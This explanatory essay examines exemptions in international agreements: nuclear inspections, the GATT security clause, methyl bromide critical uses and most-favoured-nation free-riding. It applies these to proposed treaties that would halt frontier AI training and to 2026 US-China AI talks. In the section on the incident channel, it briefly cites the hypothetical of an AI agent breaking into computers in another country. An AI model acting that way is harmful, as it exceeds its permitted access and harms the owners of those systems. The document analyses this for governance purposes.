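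The inspections raised a second question of fairness. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their civilian nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors avoided them. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian facilities to inspectors too. The United States later signed an additional protocol, in force since 2009, that gives inspectors wider access. It excludes activities that the American government decides have "direct national security significance" to the United States. Members without nuclear weapons can restrict what inspectors see at a sensitive site, but they have no such general exclusion. Inspections in the United States therefore spread the burden a little more evenly, but they don't check the country's military activities.

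### A security exception that each government applies for itself

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, military supplies, or a "war or other emergency in international relations". A government doesn't need anyone's permission to use the exception.

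For decades governments rarely used the national security exception to trade rules, and some of their reasons were odd. Sweden limited shoe imports in 1975, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. It dropped most of the limits within two years, after other members objected. One reason for restraint is that every member has the same exception, so a government that stretches it gives its trading partners an excuse to do the same.

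A WTO panel first ruled on the security clause in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia, and Russia replied that the panel could not review a security measure. The panel disagreed, holding that whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact that judges can decide. A government has more freedom to judge what is necessary, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified.

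Review did less to restrain the United States. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its claim that national security justified the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, whose exclusion programme Fotak and colleagues studied. The American government said the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions. It kept the tariffs and appealed to a body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked new appointments to it for years. A court can separate real emergencies from pretexts, but this helps only if the losing government accepts the ruling or fears how others will respond if it doesn't.

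### Exemptions for methyl bromide that shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, and it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for ordinary uses by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. A country could ask for a "critical-use" exemption under conditions the members agreed in 1997. The country had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative existed. It also had to reduce its use of the gas, draw on existing stocks and research substitutes. A committee of experts assessed each request, and a meeting of all members decided whether to grant it, usually for one year at a time.

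The United States was the largest user. Members authorised these amounts for it:

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 2012 | 1,023 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 2013 | 562 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 2014 | 442 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 2015 | 377 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 2016 | 235 |

The exemption began as a large exception to the ban, at 37% of what the country had used in 1991. It grew during its first year, when EPA (2005) released about 611 tonnes of the 2005 total from stocks in December for additional uses, but the amount fell every year after that. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) set the 2016 exemption to match a decision that members had taken by consensus in November 2014, and the United States did not ask for another. UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, reports that only one country had a critical-use exemption for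 2024 and again for 2025, and that the country had accounted for what it used.

Better substitutes explain part of the decline, but the way members granted the exemptions probably mattered too. Each exemption ended unless its holder applied again, whereas the nuclear powers keep theirs by default. Applicants had to show what alternatives they had tried. Countries whose growers had already given up the gas took part in the decision and had a commercial reason to object. In a 2024 decision published by UNEP, members described the experts' reports as independent and noted "significant reductions" in requests from many countries.

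The protocol also exempts methyl bromide fumigation that stops pests from crossing borders with traded goods. Countries need no annual approval for this use and face no limit on it, and it has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for decades. It is not fully comparable to the critical uses, because importing countries often insist on methyl bromide and substitutes are harder to find for some goods. Still, its persistence suggests that substitutes alone would not have eliminated the critical uses so quickly.

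A strawberry grower can tell a committee how much gas it uses and which alternatives it has tried. A military exemption would be harder to review this way because an army may refuse to say what it is doing.

### Free-riding when every country gets the same terms

Trade treaties also contain the best-studied example of a rule that extends relief equally. The most-favoured-nation rule requires a WTO member that lowers a tariff for one member to lower it for all. Free-riding was useful in the example of four AI developers because it discouraged companies from paying for relief that their rivals would share, but it is harmful when governments are negotiating a bargain that would benefit them all.

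Suppose a country would cut its tariff on shoes in return for concessions worth $60 million, and the cut would be worth $100 million in total to exporting countries. If two countries would gain $50 million each, both must contribute, because neither would pay $60 million to gain $50 million. If ten would gain $10 million each, seven could pay for the cut and still come out ahead, so each has reason to hope it will be one of the three that pay nothing, and the deal may never happen.

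Ludema and Mayda (2005), in *Do Countries Free Ride on MFN?*, model tariff negotiations in which countries can choose whether to take part, and those that do cannot punish the rest. They find that the best system has only the largest exporters of each product negotiate with the importer, which matches the WTO convention called the principal supplier rule. The negotiators ignore how a lower tariff would benefit countries that stay out, so they settle on a higher tariff than would be best for everyone. The problem is smaller when a few countries supply most of the product.

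To test this, Ludema and Mayda compared American tariffs from 1989 to 1999 with how concentrated each product's exporters were. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the exporters' market shares, which gives 0.5 for two equal exporters and 0.1 for ten. Tariffs were lower on products with more concentrated exporters, even after accounting for domestic politics. They found the same pattern in 1983 for tariffs but not for other trade barriers. Many of those barriers are exempt from the most-favoured-nation rule, so they reasonably treat the difference as a sign that free-riding caused the pattern.

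Governments have also evaded the rule by defining products very narrowly. In 1904 Germany lowered its tariff on certain mountain cattle for Switzerland. The cattle had to come from at least 300 metres above sea level and graze for a month each year above 800 metres. Any country could use the lower rate in principle, but the conditions were written to fit Swiss cattle. Phillips Petroleum's tax break was similarly written to fit one company, by requiring that it be based in Bartlesville and incorporated on a particular day in 1917.

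Until 1923 the United States generally prevented other countries from free-riding by offering equal treatment only to those that gave something in return. An agreement to limit dangerous AI could not withhold its benefits in this way, because a country that refused to join would still be safer and could use the time to catch up. A bargain is easier to start because frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, but what other countries will do remains uncertain.

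### Treaties that would stop frontier training everywhere

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused AI development alone, and that another country would catch up within perhaps two years if the United States and China paused together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of the plan calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

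The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be exempt from both. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would ban new training runs of that size, but people could still use existing models. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

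The agreement limits training runs by size, regardless of who conducts them, so an army's run would count the same as a company's. The EU AI Act and most other AI rules, by contrast, exempt military systems. The agreement does not give states equal power at the start, since the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and other states could join later.

To check compliance, governments would first look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about four years at half their rated speed to reach 10^24 operations, so a hidden group of that size could hardly break the ban. But they could pass 10^22,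 the level that requires approval, in about two weeks.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) admit that the plan would sacrifice useful technology, cost the industry money and give up the American lead. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI during an inspection. Inspections could leak secrets, and negotiators would have to revisit the thresholds as better algorithms let developers do more with each operation. Whether the plan is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

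Military sites are the hardest to inspect. If negotiators copied the exclusion in the American nuclear protocol, a government could train a banned AI model in a military data centre and turn inspectors away. Without the exclusion, governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most secret buildings, which the United States has not accepted for nuclear weapons.

Great powers sometimes accept equal duties on weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrows from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty bans the weapons for all 193 members and requires inspections, but lets each keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing protective equipment. The United States finished destroying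 its declared stockpile in 2023. However, many generals had come to see little use for chemical weapons, and few would say the same of advanced AI. A ban is also weaker without inspections. The treaty banning biological weapons has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it in 1972.

### An exemption for one shared project

Another group of proposals would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one international institution. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a single laboratory, owned by its member states, that alone could train models above a compute limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 operations. *Taking control* (2023) likewise combines a worldwide cap on compute with an exemption for MAGIC alone.

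The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks. It would first try to build models that match existing ones and are provably safe, and would move on to more capable ones only if it succeeded. Member states would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries, so countries that could never win an AI race alone would have a reason to join.

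Hausenloy and colleagues propose making any advanced AI development outside the laboratory illegal, which on its face includes national military projects. Enforcement is the weak point. The proposal relies first on cloud companies, which already know how much computing their customers use, to block large training runs, but a government with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud company. The proposal also adds controls on the supply of chips and makes member states responsible for checking one another, but it doesn't address the legal details or political feasibility.

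They also warn that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They add that a safer design may be less capable, and that admitting scientists from every member state would make secrets harder to keep. They therefore propose letting all countries join the moratorium but only some take part in the most sensitive research. That would bring back some of the inequality of the nuclear treaty.

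Control of the exempt laboratory would be extremely valuable because everyone else would be bound by the treaty. Members would fight over where to build it, whom it employed and who could see its models. The host government could seize it. Contracts can stop individual scientists from joining a competitor, but a state could still leave the treaty with what its scientists had learned.

Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A treaty imposing a moratorium on AI would face the same dispute over timing if one country had a clear lead when the moratorium began.

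Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human intentions. Supporters of MAGIC can reply that it would stop whenever it couldn't prove its models safe. But its members might press it to continue, because it would have promised them scientific and economic benefits.

### The talks between the United States and China

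Neither government has proposed anything close to these treaties. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next round would take place by November. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

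US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims place no limits on training, so there is nothing yet to seek exemption from. The incident channel could come closest to imposing a duty. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it might cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. If a company or military laboratory were exempt from the domestic rules, its government might not learn of an incident and so could not report it.

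On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. Such an agreement is unusual because most AI rules exclude military uses. It also seems broader than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

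VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor it and still have to decide how much human involvement is enough. For example, a commander who approves a hundred targets a minute from a computer's list is involved in every decision. Each government can therefore decide for itself what it has promised, with less outside review than the GATT clause allows.

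The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that new American restrictions on advanced AI chips had caused fresh friction just before the Shenzhen meeting. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in early December the two presidents were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Their armed forces had still not finished a separate memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.
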